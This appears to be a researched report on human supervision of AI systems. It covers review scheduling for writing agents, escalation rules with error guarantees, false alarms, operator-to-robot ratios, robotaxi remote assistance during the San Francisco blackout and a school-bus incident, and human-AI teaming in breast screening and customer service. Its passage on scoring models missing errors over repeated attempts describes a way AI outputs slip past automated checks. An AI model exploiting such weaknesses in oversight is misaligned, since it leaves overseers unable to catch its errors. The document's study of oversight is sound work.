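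These 2021 results come from robots that learned from only 20 to 30 demonstrations, so the success rates are a poor guide to how well current robots perform. The group later developed Fleet-DAgger, which shares operators among many robots. The 2026 *AURA* simulations of city robots still showed a trade-off between the number of interventions and their length.

### Where to place checks in a long task

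Some failures develop too gradually for a system to detect that it needs help. A writing agent that misunderstands what its user wants may confidently produce ten pages of the wrong report. Rather than wait for the agent to ask, the user can schedule reviews in advance, but if she has time for only three, she has to decide when to do them.

Luo and Ding (2026), in *Nonuniformity Principle in Human-AI Coworking*, prove that the gaps between reviews should stay the same or grow as the task goes on. Their proof applies to a fixed number of reviews and makes four main assumptions:

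- The agent drifts further from what the user wants the longer it works without a review.
- It drifts at the same rate after every review, whether early or late in the task.
- Each review removes the same fraction of the error in the work done since the last one.
- Later reviews cost more, because there is more to read.

The last assumption is the reason for reviewing early. If reviews cost nothing, the best gaps between them are almost equal. If the cost rises steeply enough, all the reviews should come at the very start. The result doesn't cover the stretch of work after the last review, which can be shorter than the gaps before it.

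To see how much timing matters, suppose a task has ten stages and three reviews. Error grows by one unit for each stage since the last review, a review removes 80% of it, and reviewing after stage *n* costs 0.4*n*. With these values, Luo and Ding's method recommends reviews after stages 1, 4 and 9.

| Reviews after stages | Remaining error | Cost of reviewing | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 4 and 9 | 5.4 | 5.6 | 11.0 |
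| 2, 5 and 8 | 6.0 | 6.0 | 12.0 |
| 7, 8 and 9 | 7.0 | 9.6 | 16.6 |
| 1, 2 and 3 | 28.6 | 2.4 | 31.0 |

The best schedule is only about 8% better than one with nearly even gaps. Bunching the reviews together is much worse, and bunching them at the start is the worst option here, even though it satisfies the rule about gaps.

Luo and Ding's two experiments give the rule some support, but no people took part. In the first, one language model wrote the related-work sections of 40 research papers, and a second model both reviewed the drafts in place of a human and scored the results out of 10. The sections scored 5.06 with early reviews (after stages 1, 4 and 9), 5.01 with nearly evenly spaced reviews (2, 5 and 8) and 5.05 with late reviews (7, 8 and 9). These differences are well within the margin of error, but all three schedules did better than no reviews, which scored 3.93. The early schedule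 required 38% less reading than the late one, but only 5% less than the nearly even one.

In the second experiment, a model built ten web pages. The schedule with reviews after stages 1, 3 and 6 scored highest, at 7.74, but the nearly even schedule scored 7.56, and the 1, 4 and 9 schedule, which also has growing gaps, scored 7.04. The experiments are better evidence for having some reviews than for any particular spacing.

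The assumptions also don't fit every task. If the user can see what has changed since her last review and needs to read only that, later reviews needn't take more effort, and evenly spaced reviews make sense again. If an agent is about to do something irreversible at stage 8, such as sending the report to a client, she should review the work at that point, whatever the schedule.

### An escalation rule with a quality guarantee

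A firm can also set the threshold for asking for help by testing it, without trusting the system's confidence scores. *Principled Human–AI Collaboration in Agentic Workflows* (Cho and Sun, 2026) does this for a common arrangement in which one AI model writes an answer and another scores it. If the score is too low, the first model tries again. If no answer scores highly enough within a set number of attempts, the task goes to a human expert.

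The firm has to choose the passing score and the number of attempts. Under Cho and Sun's method, experts first mark a sample of the answers that would have gone out. A statistical test then checks whether each combination of passing score and attempts keeps the error rate convincingly below the firm's limit, correcting for the many combinations tested. Of the combinations that pass this test, the firm picks the one that automates the most work. If none passes, every task goes to an expert.

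With an error limit of 5% and a confidence level of 90%, there is at most a 10% chance that the method selects a rule with an error rate above 5%. This holds even if the scores are badly calibrated, but only if later tasks resemble the test tasks and the models stay the same. The firm would therefore have to repeat the test after a model update.

Cho and Sun tested the method on 8,495 questions about company financial reports, with three passing scores and up to ten attempts. They compared it with releasing an answer after several high scores in a row.

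| Rule | Share automated | Errors among released answers |
|---|---|---|
| Tested rule, 1,000 expert evaluations | 2.5% | 1.2% |
| Tested rule, 5,000 expert evaluations | 24.2% | 1.2% |
| Five scores of at least 0.95 in a row | 76.9% | 5.7% |
| Three perfect scores in a row | 1.3% | 0% |

With 1,000 evaluations, 27 of 30 trial runs produced no rule that could be approved, so every question went to experts. With 5,000, nearly all runs produced a rule that releases an answer after a single perfect score within ten attempts. If marking an answer takes an expert as long as answering the question, the firm would have to process about 20,700 questions to save as much expert time as the 5,000 evaluations took. The experiment used answers from an existing benchmark, corrected by the researchers, instead of real experts' judgments.

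Allowing more attempts can make the released answers worse. In a test on harder questions, with the passing score set at 0.90, 13% of the answers that passed on the first attempt were wrong, compared with 25% of those that passed only on a later attempt. Repeated attempts give the writing model more chances to produce an error that the scoring model misses.

The guarantee is less useful for rare, serious failures. Approving a rule that allows all ten attempts would take 88 released answers with no errors if the limit were 5%, but about 7,200 if it were 0.0625%, the original asking threshold. The limit also applies to the average error rate across released answers, whereas the asking threshold applies to each answer. An average error rate of 1.2% can include a group of answers that are wrong 20% of the time, which the firm should have sent to an expert.

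### Why most alarms are false

When failures are rare, even a good detector produces mostly false alarms. Suppose an AI fails on 100 of 100,000 tasks, and a detector flags 90% of failures and 1% of successes. It raises 90 true alarms and 999 false ones, so only about 8% of its alarms are true. If the AI becomes ten times more reliable and the detector stays the same, fewer than 1% will be true.

These alarms are still worth answering in principle. With *d* = 0.8 and *L* = $10,000, answering an alarm that has an 8% chance of being true costs $5 and prevents about $660 of harm on average. But people stop answering them. In a 1995 experiment by Bliss, Gilson and Deaton, most participants responded to alarms about as often as the alarms were true.

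A detector that misses more failures can therefore prevent more harm. Suppose a stricter detector flags 60% of failures and 0.05% of successes, and the person repairs every failure if she answers its alarm.

| | Sensitive detector | Strict detector |
|---|---|---|
| True alarms | 90 | 60 |
| False alarms | 999 | 50 |
| Failures repaired if she answers every alarm | 90 | 60 |
| Failures repaired if she answers as often as alarms are true | 7 | 33 |

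The sensitive detector is better for someone who answers every alarm, such as an operator whose only job is to respond, but the strict one is better for someone who has learned to expect false alarms. A firm that tests only the detector will choose the sensitive one in both cases, because it flags more failures.

The firm may not have to choose between them if it can separate alarms by urgency. The system could interrupt her only for the 110 alarms from the strict detector and put the rest in a list for her to check later. But the list helps only with failures that she can still repair when she gets to it.

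## How many systems can one person supervise?

If a machine can signal when it needs help, nobody has to watch it all the time, and one person can back up many machines. This cuts the standby cost per machine. But a request may have to wait while everyone is busy, and a power cut or a storm can make hundreds of machines send requests at once.

### What sharing saves

Robotics researchers call the maximum number of machines one operator can support "fan-out". It equals the average time between a machine's requests divided by the average time the operator takes to handle each request.

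In a hypothetical fleet of 3,000 robotaxis, each needs an operator's help once every two hours, for two minutes each time. One operator could then support at most 60 vehicles. The fleet would generate 1,500 requests an hour, or 50 hours of work, so 70 operators would be busy about 71% of the time. At $30 an hour each, the operators would cost 70 cents per vehicle-hour, compared with $30 for a safety driver in every car.

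Standard queueing formulas give the waiting times below. They assume that requests arrive independently and that handling times vary at random around two minutes.

| Fleet | Operators | Vehicles per operator | Requests that wait | Average wait for those requests | Cost per vehicle-hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 vehicles | 5 | 12 | 0.4% | 30 seconds | $2.50 |
| 3,000 vehicles | 70 | 43 | 0.5% | 6 seconds | $0.70 |
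| 3,000 vehicles | 55 | 55 | 38% | 24 seconds | $0.55 |
| 3,000 vehicles, each operator with her own group | 70 | 43 | 71% | 7 minutes | $0.70 |

A small fleet needs more operators per vehicle than a large one because a few simultaneous requests can occupy most of its staff. Large companies therefore have a cost advantage, but only if their operators share one queue. If each operator has her own 43 vehicles, a request has to wait when she is busy, even if 20 of her colleagues are free.

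On an ordinary day, the company could cut its operators from 70 to 55 without much harm. More requests would wait, but not for long. On a bad day, however, the smaller staff would have little spare capacity, because 55 operators can handle only 10% more requests than usual, while 70 can handle 40% more.

The two minutes must also include the time an operator needs to work out what is happening around a vehicle she hasn't been watching. If that adds 30 seconds, 70 operators are busy 89% of the time.

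### When every vehicle asks at once

Suppose a power cut makes each vehicle request help three times as often. Now 4,500 requests arrive each hour, but 70 operators can answer only 2,100, so the backlog initially grows by 2,400 an hour. If vehicles stop while they wait, about 800 will be waiting after half an hour.

The backlog grows more slowly after that, because a vehicle that is already waiting doesn't send another request. It levels off when about 1,600 of the 3,000 vehicles are standing still and a new request takes about 44 minutes to reach an operator. Once the power returns and vehicles send requests at the normal rate, the operators need more than an hour and a half to clear the queue.

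The company would need 150 operators to keep up with the surge. The extra 80 would cost about $21 million a year and would have almost nothing to do on most days. It is usually cheaper to have the vehicles send fewer requests during a surge, or to take some off the road before the queue builds up.

The asking threshold also depends on the length of the queue. It was about 0.06% in the earlier example, where an intervention cost $5. If a stopped vehicle costs its passengers and other road users $2 a minute, a 44-minute wait raises the cost of asking to about $93 and the threshold to about 1.2%. A vehicle with a 0.5% chance of being wrong should therefore ask if an operator is free, but carry on if the wait is 44 minutes.

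### How Fleet-DAgger ranks robots for attention

When requests outnumber operators, the company also has to decide which machines get help first. *Fleet-DAgger* (Hoque, Chen and colleagues, 2022) proposes a family of methods for robots that learn from the people who help them. The software gives each robot a priority score and sends each free person to the highest-scoring robot that nobody is helping. The person stays with that robot for a minimum time to avoid constant switching. A robot with a score of zero gets no help even if people are free.

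The version that Hoque and colleagues favour puts stuck robots first, such as one that has fallen over or dropped an object. Robots that are uncertain what to do come second, and those at risk of getting stuck come third.

A stuck robot needs a physical reset, because a person guiding it remotely can't lift it off the floor. In the main experiments, a reset takes a person five time steps, while each remote action takes one. Early in training, the software leaves stuck robots where they are, because a robot that walks badly would soon fall again. People do more good at that stage by guiding a few robots and letting the whole fleet learn from those corrections.

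Hoque and colleagues judge each method by its "return on human effort":

return = (people ÷ robots) × total reward ÷ (1 + total time spent helping)

In their simulations, the reward is the number of completed tasks, and they measure helping time in hundreds of time steps. Suppose 100 robots with 10 supervisors complete 600 tasks with 2,000 steps of help. The return is 0.1 × 600/(1 + 20), or about 2.9. If the robots complete 700 tasks with 4,000 steps of help, the return falls to 1.7. But the extra help is still worthwhile if 100 more tasks are worth more than 2,000 steps of a person's time.

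The measure also leaves out the cost of standby time. If the company in this example hired ten more supervisors and they did nothing, the return would double to 5.7, even though the wage bill would also double. Anyone deciding how many supervisors to employ would need to include the wages paid for standby time.

The main simulations had 100 robots and 10 supervisors, which were themselves computer programs. The favoured method completed more tasks than the alternatives during training and had up to 8.8 times their return on human effort. One of the alternatives assigned help at random but used about the same amount of it, so it is a good test of the ranking itself. After training, Hoque and colleagues let the robots work without remote guidance, though they still got physical resets:

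| Tasks completed after training | Random assignment | Ranked assignment | Supervisor program doing all the work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walking on two legs | 746 | 771 | 894 |
| Walking on four legs | 207 | 257 | 293 |
| Manipulating a cube with a robotic hand | 7,360 | 6,033 | 21,609 |

The two-legged robots learned only slightly more from help assigned by ranking than from help assigned at random, and the robotic hands learned less. In the hand task, ranking's advantage during training must have come from better-timed help, not from better learning.

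Hoque and colleagues also varied the number of supervisors for 100 robots. In the walking tasks, robots fell faster than a single supervisor could reset them. Fifty supervisors achieved little more than 25, and 10 gave the highest return. Ten robots per supervisor is far fewer than in the robotaxi example, because these robots were still learning and often fell.

The method's lead was small in a test with four real robot arms, which pushed blocks while two of the researchers supervised. People may choose any of several equally good pushes, so a robot that has learned from them can look uncertain when it doesn't need help.

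The model assumes that people can switch between robots instantly and understand each situation perfectly. It also assumes that robots don't affect one another, which is often false on a road.

### What robotaxi companies disclose

Robotaxi companies already share operators among vehicles, but they publish little about it. In February 2026, US Senator Edward Markey sent questions to seven companies that run self-driving cars or trucks, and his office reported their answers in *Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026).

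| Company | Where the operators work | One-way delay in milliseconds | Can they drive the vehicle? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aurora (trucks) | Texas, Pennsylvania | Not given | No |
| May Mobility | Michigan | 100–140 | No |
| Motional | Nevada | 300 from the vehicle, 80 back | No |
| Nuro | United States | 200 | No |
| Tesla | Texas, California | Not given | Yes, at up to 10 mph |
| Waymo | Arizona, Michigan, the Philippines | 150 from the US, 250 from abroad | No |
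| Zoox | United States | 333 at worst | No |

Most of these companies use remote assistance, in which the vehicle stays in control and the operator answers a question or suggests a path. Tesla says its operators take direct control only as a last resort, to move a vehicle stuck in a bad place. Waymo has a tool that can move a stopped car off a fast road at 2 mph, but says it has used the tool only in training.

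Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) gives the most detail about staffing. It reports about 70 agents on duty worldwide at any time for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles. That is about 43 vehicles per agent, although the ratio is lower for vehicles on the road because some are parked or charging.

These figures give a rough standby cost. Keeping seventy agents on duty around the clock takes 11,760 hours of work a week. In that week, Waymo's cars drive about four million miles and provide about 400,000 rides. At $20 an hour, the agents cost about six cents a mile, compared with 33 cents for the time of a driver who supervises her own car. The true figure may be lower if Waymo pays less in the Philippines, but it would be higher if it included the crews who fetch stranded cars.

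A commentary quoted in Human Progress' *As of February 17, 2026, Waymo has approximately 70 remote assistance agents* argues that Waymo's ratio of agents to vehicles proves the cars handle the vast majority of situations alone. It contrasts Waymo with China, where it says regulators long required about one remote operator for every three vehicles before loosening the rule. The ratio limits how much help Waymo's cars can get. Even if the agents never paused, they could give each vehicle an average of only 84 seconds of attention an hour. But that could be one 84-second request or 14 six-second requests, so the ratio doesn't show how often the cars need help.

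All seven companies refused to tell Markey how often their cars request remote help. *Aurora Responses to Request for Information* (Interiano, 2026) says only that the frequency varies. May Mobility argues that companies count requests differently, so comparing their figures could mislead people. In its letter, Waymo calls the figure a trade secret and says the raw count isn't a useful measure, because its cars sometimes ask for help when they could confidently proceed and resolve the vast majority of requests before an agent answers.

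Markey argues that frequent interventions would undermine the companies' claims about autonomy, and that the public needs the number to judge the risk. He also objects to Waymo's use of overseas agents, who hold local driving licences instead of American ones, and to the lack of a federal limit on delays.

The companies are right that a raw count would be hard to interpret, but they could publish the number of requests that agents answer and how often the answers change what the vehicle does. Without those numbers, outsiders can't calculate the intervention cost or tell how large a surge the staff could handle. Motional's letter, for example, gives only a share. Help with unusual stationary obstacles fell from about 90% of its remote interactions in 2022 to about 6%, which could happen even if the total number of interactions rose.

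Markey's concern about transmission delays is weaker, because an agent who takes several seconds to read and answer a question won't be much slower if her connection adds a tenth of a second each way. Delay matters more for remote driving. Research cited by Markey suggests that remote driving can become dangerous at a delay of 300 milliseconds, in which time a car going 10 mph moves about 1.3 metres. Tesla, the only one of the seven companies whose operators can drive a vehicle at that speed, didn't give its delays.

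In March 2026, the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey (2026) announced that he was working on a bill to set standards for operators' location, qualifications and delays, and to require companies to report on their operations. Markey, a Democrat, also asked NHTSA to investigate. In February, Republican congressman Buddy Carter had asked the Transportation Department to investigate Waymo's use of workers in the Philippines, according to Reuters' *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026).

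### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to about 30% of San Francisco. Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that they sometimes request confirmation of their plan from a human agent. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions that day, but they sent so many requests that the agents fell behind.

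In a filing to California's regulator, Waymo says its cars had no notable problems for the first few hours. At about 5 pm, requests rose far above normal, and some cars waited at dark junctions for an answer. Waymo suspended its ride service at about 5:55 pm and began parking its cars or calling them back to the depot.

More than 1,500 robotaxis stalled, according to San Francisco's transport authority (SFCTA, 2026). This probably counts stoppages rather than separate cars, since Waymo had only about 1,000 cars in the city (Axios, *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies*, 2025). In at least 63 cases, someone had to retrieve the car by hand. The city's emergency crews moved at least two of these cars, and Waymo's roadside staff or contractors presumably moved most of the others.

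Stalled cars also delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the substation fire that had caused the power cut. City officials said Waymo had been slow to respond to them too, taking almost an hour in one case.

Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune (2025) that the cause appeared to be an "operational management failure" rather than a fault in the cars' software. He thought Waymo should have suspended its service as soon as cars began having trouble. Zoox says in its letter to Markey that it has a similar safeguard, monitoring how busy its operators are and reducing the number of available robotaxis if the operators have too much to do.

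Waymo says it introduced the confirmation checks out of caution when it was starting out. A low threshold for requesting confirmation adds little burden when a fleet is small and agents are often free. By December, the same threshold could overwhelm them.

Waymo has since given its cars more information about power cuts, so they can cross dark junctions with fewer checks. That is probably a better remedy than hiring enough agents for a rare surge, provided the cars handle these junctions well. The 7,000 crossings are some evidence that they do, but Waymo doesn't say how many of the crossings relied on an agent's answer.

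The update may not help in a different emergency. The blackout also knocked out mobile networks, and adding agents can't help a car that is unable to contact them. Koopman argues in Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025) that regulators should now demand proof that robotaxis can cope with an earthquake.

Waymo also told the city that it had created a system for prioritizing problems. Scoring each car separately may not be enough. Stanford CIS, a centre for internet law, points out that some stalled robotaxis were blocking others. If one car is blocking ten more, an agent should free it first, even if another car looks more urgent on its own.

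The public still knows little about what happened during the San Francisco blackout. Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026) reports that Waymo cited trade secrets when California's regulator asked in January how many cars had stalled. At a city hearing in March, the company declined to say how long its cars had blocked traffic, how many operators it had relative to its fleet size, or when it would be able to respond faster. It had published its worldwide totals two weeks earlier, but these don't show how many agents were free to help San Francisco that night.

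### Wrong advice about a school bus

Operators can also cause harm by answering wrongly. At about 7:55 am on 12 January 2026, an empty Waymo car in Austin, Texas, drove towards a school bus that was picking up children. The bus had its red lights flashing and its stop arms out, so Texas law required drivers in both directions to stop. The car stopped and sent a remote agent a query about whether this was a school bus with active signals. The agent answered "No", and the car drove past the bus.

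Nobody was hurt. According to the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB)'s preliminary report, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), five other vehicles also passed the bus illegally. The agent was in Novi, Michigan, so Waymo's use of overseas staff can't explain the mistake. The NTSB has not yet determined the cause.

This was close to a mistaken takeover in the cost formula's terms, although the agent never controlled the car. The car would have waited safely if nobody had answered. One incident can't show how often agents make such mistakes, but it does show that they make them.

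It also exposes a weakness in the companies' main safeguard. All seven told Markey that their vehicles would ignore dangerous advice. That can work if an agent suggests a path and the car's sensors detect a cyclist in the way. It works less well when the car asks a question it can't answer itself, because it then has little basis for rejecting a wrong answer.

An agent who joins for a few seconds also has little time to understand the scene. Waymo assesses its agents on speed as well as accuracy, which may encourage them to rush. When a wrong "no" could kill a child and a wrong "yes" would only delay the car briefly, the company could require two agents to answer "no" before the car moves. If each wrongly answered "no" 1% of the time and their mistakes were independent, both would do so once in 10,000 cases. The benefit would be smaller if a poor camera view misled them both.

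Waymo's cars had passed school buses before, and such advice was not known to be the cause. In December, the company recalled its cars to update their software after Texas officials reported at least 19 illegal passes, according to The Star's *NTSB says Waymo robotaxis illegally passed stopped school buses in new incidents* (2026). The January incident came about a month after the recall, and Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle* (2026) reports another incident in Austin on 25 March.

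## Do people and AI together do better than either alone?

A person helped by an AI usually does better than she would alone, but often worse than the AI would alone. For the pair to do better than either, they have to make different mistakes, and she has to recognise which of them is right when they disagree.

### Settling disagreements

In an invented example, a doctor and an AI read scans that either show a disease or don't. She is right 80% of the time, the AI is right 90% of the time, and their mistakes are unrelated. They agree on the right answer for 72% of scans and on the wrong one for 2%. They disagree about the other 26%, made up of 18% where the AI is right and 8% where she is right. The doctor makes the final decision, so their joint accuracy depends on how she settles the disagreements.

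| Disagreements she settles correctly | Joint accuracy |
|---|---|
| 31% (she always keeps her own answer) | 80% |
| 50% | 85% |
| 69% (she always accepts the AI's answer) | 90% |
| 80% | 93% |
| 100% | 98% |

If the doctor settles half of her disagreements with the AI correctly, the two together do better than she would alone but worse than the AI would alone. She improves on the AI only if she settles more than 69% of them correctly. This gets harder as the AI improves. If the AI is right 99.9% of the time and the doctor 99%, she would have to settle more than 91% of their disagreements correctly.

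A reader and an AI have less to gain from working together if their mistakes overlap. If the reader misjudges every scan that the AI misjudges, plus another 10%, the AI is right whenever they disagree, and she can do no better than accept its answer. If the two are equally accurate but make unrelated mistakes, they have more to gain, because she only has to settle just over half of their disagreements correctly for the pair to do better than either alone. Zanardelli's simulations did not include this skill at settling disagreements, since they fixed in advance how the two scores combined.

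### The 2024 meta-analysis

In 2024, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone published a meta-analysis of 106 experiments in *Nature Human Behaviour*. On average, people with AI did better than people alone, but about a quarter of a standard deviation worse than the better of the two alone. Combinations tended to beat both when the person was better than the AI, and to do worse than the AI alone when the AI was better. Dell'Acqua's recruiters fit this pattern, since those given the 85%-accurate AI did about ten points worse than the AI would have done alone.

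One likely reason is that people favour their own judgment, which does little harm when it is better than the AI's. Combinations also did worse when people had to make a decision, such as whether a review was fake, than when they had to create something, though few of the experiments tested creative tasks.

These experiments date from 2020 to mid-2023. AI has improved a great deal since then and probably now outperforms people at more tasks. In most of the experiments, a person saw the AI's answer and then made the final decision. Very few divided the cases between the AI and the person. Newer evidence from medicine largely confirms the result for people who review the AI's advice, but is more encouraging about dividing the cases.

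Requiring a person and an AI together to beat both the person alone and the AI alone is also a stricter test than some decisions need. If the law or the risk of rare disasters prevents a hospital from letting an AI diagnose patients alone, it should compare doctors' performance with and without AI.

### Radiologists who review an AI's advice

Moehring and his collaborators gave hundreds of radiologists predictions from an AI that was more accurate than about three-quarters of them. According to Wharton Human AI Research, radiologists with the AI did about as well on average as those without it. They used its predictions but gave them too little weight compared with their own judgment. They also double-counted information that both they and the AI had seen, and they did worse when the AI was uncertain.

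Suppose a patient has a 10% chance of a disease and the scan shows a shadow that multiplies the odds by four. The patient's chance is now about 31%. If the AI reports the same odds because it has seen the same shadow, the radiologist has learned nothing. If she double-counts the shadow by multiplying the odds by four again, she will put the chance at 64% and may order a biopsy that the patient doesn't need.

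*ESR Essentials*, a set of recommendations from the European Society of Breast Imaging, cites a breast-imaging experiment with a more favourable result. With AI, radiologists detected 86% of cancers instead of 83%, and correctly cleared 79% of healthy women instead of 77%. Reading took about two and a half minutes either way. In ordinary screening, where about five women in 1,000 have cancer, the same gains would mean 20 fewer false alarms per 1,000 women but only one extra cancer found per 6,700. Experiments like this usually include a far higher proportion of women with cancer than real screening does, so radiologists may behave differently in practice.

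Radiologists can also give too little weight to good advice and still follow bad advice. In 2023, Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate how suspicious mammograms looked, and showed them ratings that supposedly came from an AI. The most experienced group chose the correct rating 82% of the time when the suggestion was right and 46% when it was wrong. For the least experienced, accuracy fell from 80% to 20%. Even the most experienced group had trouble telling which advice to reject, though all the radiologists might have done better if a patient's treatment had depended on the answer.

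These experiments measured accuracy and sometimes reading time. They didn't measure what happened to patients, whether checking the AI tired the doctors, or whether doctors worried about being blamed for overruling it. They also couldn't detect slow changes in skill or habits, which the Polish colonoscopy study raised as a possibility.

### Breast screening where the AI sorts the scans

In many European screening programmes, two radiologists read every mammogram. The second reading finds few additional cancers. Lång, Josefsson and colleagues, in *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*, cite an estimate of 0.44 per 1,000 women. At a hypothetical $3 per reading, the second reading costs about $6,800 per additional cancer found.

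An AI can help by choosing which scans need a second reading. Lång and her colleagues tested this in MASAI, a Swedish trial that randomly assigned almost 106,000 women to AI-supported screening or the usual two readings. The AI gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10, with about a tenth of examinations at each level. One radiologist read examinations scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10. In earlier studies, the highest-scoring tenth contained almost 90% of the cancers that screening found.

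In the MASAI trial, the AI advised the radiologists as well as sorting the examinations. They saw its score for every examination, and for about the riskiest 30% it also marked suspicious areas, which they viewed after reading the scan without the marks. They were told to call back women whose scores were in the top 1% unless the alarm was obviously false. The trial therefore can't show how much of the result came from sorting and how much from advice.

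Among the first 80,000 women, radiologists did 83,231 readings without AI and 46,345 with it, or 44% fewer. The final results come from *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, by Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, and the cancer counts come from NDTV's *AI-Supported Mammography More Effective Than Standard Screenings For Breast Cancer*.

| | With AI | Two radiologists |
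|---|---|---|
| Women | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Cancers found later, before the next screening was due or within two years | 82 | 93 |
| Share of these cancers found at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Healthy women correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Interval cancers, which appear after a clear result, were the trial's main outcome because they are often more aggressive. NDTV reports that AI reduced them by 12%, but the difference could easily be due to chance, since the true effect could be anywhere from a 35% reduction to an 18% increase. Gommers and colleagues set out to rule out an increase of more than 20%, and narrowly did so.

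The rise in cancers found at screening is much clearer, but some of it may not be a benefit. The AI group had 65 more cancers in total, although random assignment should have made the two groups about equally likely to have cancer. Some of the gap may be chance. The rest would be cancers that would otherwise have come to light more than two years later, or that would never have caused trouble. Treating the latter only does harm. In *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, an expert panel takes a favourable view because most of the extra tumours were small and invasive and had not spread to the lymph nodes. That is encouraging, but it doesn't show how many of the women would have become ill. If AI mainly finds cancers earlier, the women in the AI group should have fewer cancers at later screenings.

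Kristina Lång, lead author of the Swedish trial of AI in breast cancer screening, told The Straits Times that a full economic analysis was still under way (*AI screening helps catch aggressive breast cancers earlier, Swedish trial finds*). The trial hasn't shown whether AI prevents deaths, and it counted readings rather than the time they took. Most of the radiologists were experienced, and they used one AI system and one type of mammography machine.

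The AI group needed 0.92 fewer readings per woman, which would save about $2.76 if each reading costs $3. It also had about one more recall per 1,000 women, though that difference could be due to chance. If each recall costs $500 in tests, time and worry, the extra recalls would reduce the saving by about 56 cents per woman. On these rough figures, the programme would break even if the AI cost about $2.20 per woman, before counting any gain or loss in health.

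### Can the AI clear scans by itself?

The MASAI trial compared one or two radiologists working with AI to two radiologists working without it. It shows that AI can take over much of the second reader's work, but because no group used AI alone, it doesn't show whether the first reader is still necessary.

The best evidence on removing the first reader comes from a Spanish trial in which nobody read the scans that the AI rated low-risk. According to a summary from France's Institut national du cancer, radiologists' workload fell by 64% and detection rose from 6.3 to 7.3 cancers per 1,000 women, but recalls rose by almost 15%. Detection and recalls both rose with ordinary digital mammograms but stayed stable with tomosynthesis, which builds a three-dimensional image. The trial compared two ways of reading the same women's scans and didn't assign women at random.

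Letting the AI decide about every scan would probably cause many more false alarms. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* (Ciurescu, Buciu and colleagues, 2026) pooled nine sets of results for AI without a radiologist. The AI detected 73% of cancers and correctly cleared 92.4% of healthy women. That is about 76 false alarms per 1,000 healthy women, compared with 15 in either group of MASAI. The comparison is rough because the populations and alarm thresholds differed, but it suggests that radiologists are useful mainly for dismissing the AI's false alarms.

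People also sometimes dismiss AI advice that is correct. *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening* used past scans from 50,000 women at two centres in England's health service. An AI replaced the second reader, and radiologists settled the disputed cases. This was no less accurate than using two human readers, within the study's 5% margin, and took less work. The radiologists correctly overruled many of the AI's false alarms, but they also overruled it on some women who later turned out to have cancer. To find those cancers, they would have had to trust the AI about something they couldn't see themselves.

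Other studies found less favourable results for detection than MASAI. Sossavi, Roy and Molière (2026), in *Artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening*, pooled 13 studies of about a million screenings and found that programmes with AI detected almost exactly as many cancers as two radiologists did, with no clear change in recalls. Ciurescu and colleagues found a 22% increase in detection across five non-randomised studies. Their estimate from one randomised and two paired trials was 13%, but the margin of error included zero. They warn that the larger gain may reflect differences between the women or clinics.

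The case for AI sorting is therefore stronger on saved work than on extra cancers found. Saving work is valuable even if accuracy stays the same, especially where radiologists are scarce. Two trials should provide clearer evidence. The Norwegian Institute of Public Health's *AIMS Norway* describes a randomised trial comparing radiologists working with AI against two radiologists, and CNA's *England launches world's largest AI-aided breast cancer screening trial* (2026) reports plans to include nearly 700,000 women over three years.

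### Alibaba's customer service experiment

A radiologist can read a scan independently of the AI, but a customer-service worker who takes over a chat has to continue from what the AI has already said. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions*, studied such takeovers on Taobao, a shopping site owned by the Chinese company Alibaba.

In August 2024, Alibaba tested an AI agent that could talk to customers and resolve standard problems by itself. The experiment covered 647 workers and 680,676 chats. Workers handled every chat for the first two weeks. From 15 August, 302 randomly chosen workers supervised the agent on the chats it was eligible to handle, about 6% of the total, and handled their other chats themselves. The other 345 workers continued without the agent.

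The supervisors were on the loop, because the AI agent replied without waiting for approval, though Wang and colleagues call this human-in-the-loop. A supervisor could take over a chat at any time. Software monitored each chat and handed it to a supervisor if the customer seemed angry or asked for something the agent couldn't do.

The results below compare how the two groups' work changed after 15 August.

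| | Eligible chats | Workers' other chats | All chats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | −16.8% | −1.8% | −3.2% |
| Rating, from 1 to 5 | −0.412 | +0.091 | +0.055* |
| Customers who came back about the same problem within a week | +2.3 points* | +0.2 points* | +0.3 points* |

\* Could easily be chance.

On eligible chats, customers got faster but less satisfying service. The average chat lasted just under eight minutes, so if eligible chats were of typical length, customers saved about 75 seconds. If their time is worth $20 an hour, that saving is worth about 42 cents. These customers were worse off if they would have paid more than that to avoid the drop in satisfaction.

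Repeat contacts on eligible chats didn't clearly change, but the experiment doesn't rule out an increase. When Wang and colleagues analysed the data by hour instead of by day, repeat contacts rose by 2.5 points, an increase unlikely to be due to chance.

The workers' other chats improved slightly, even though the agent took no part in them. Workers with the agent switched away from these chats less often and spent about six fewer seconds away from each one. Wang and colleagues suggest that handing over some routine work let people concentrate on the rest. Pay may also have helped, because Wang and colleagues describe a quality bonus for these chats but only payment by volume for chats eligible for the agent. Workers could collect the volume payment for chats the agent handled while they worked for the bonus on the others.

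This improvement was small, but it applied to 94% of chats, so it could outweigh the damage to the other 6%. Averaged over all chats, the gain is about 0.086 rating points and the loss is about 0.024. An experiment limited to the chats the agent handled would have missed the larger effect.

### Technical failures, angry customers and early takeovers

The agent finished only 35% of its chats without a takeover. Wang and colleagues studied the takeovers by matching 11,069 of the agent's chats with similar ones that people handled from start to finish.

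| Reason for takeover | Share of chats | Length | Rating | Repeat contacts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technical failure | 44.1% | +19.1% | −0.007* | +0.4 points* |
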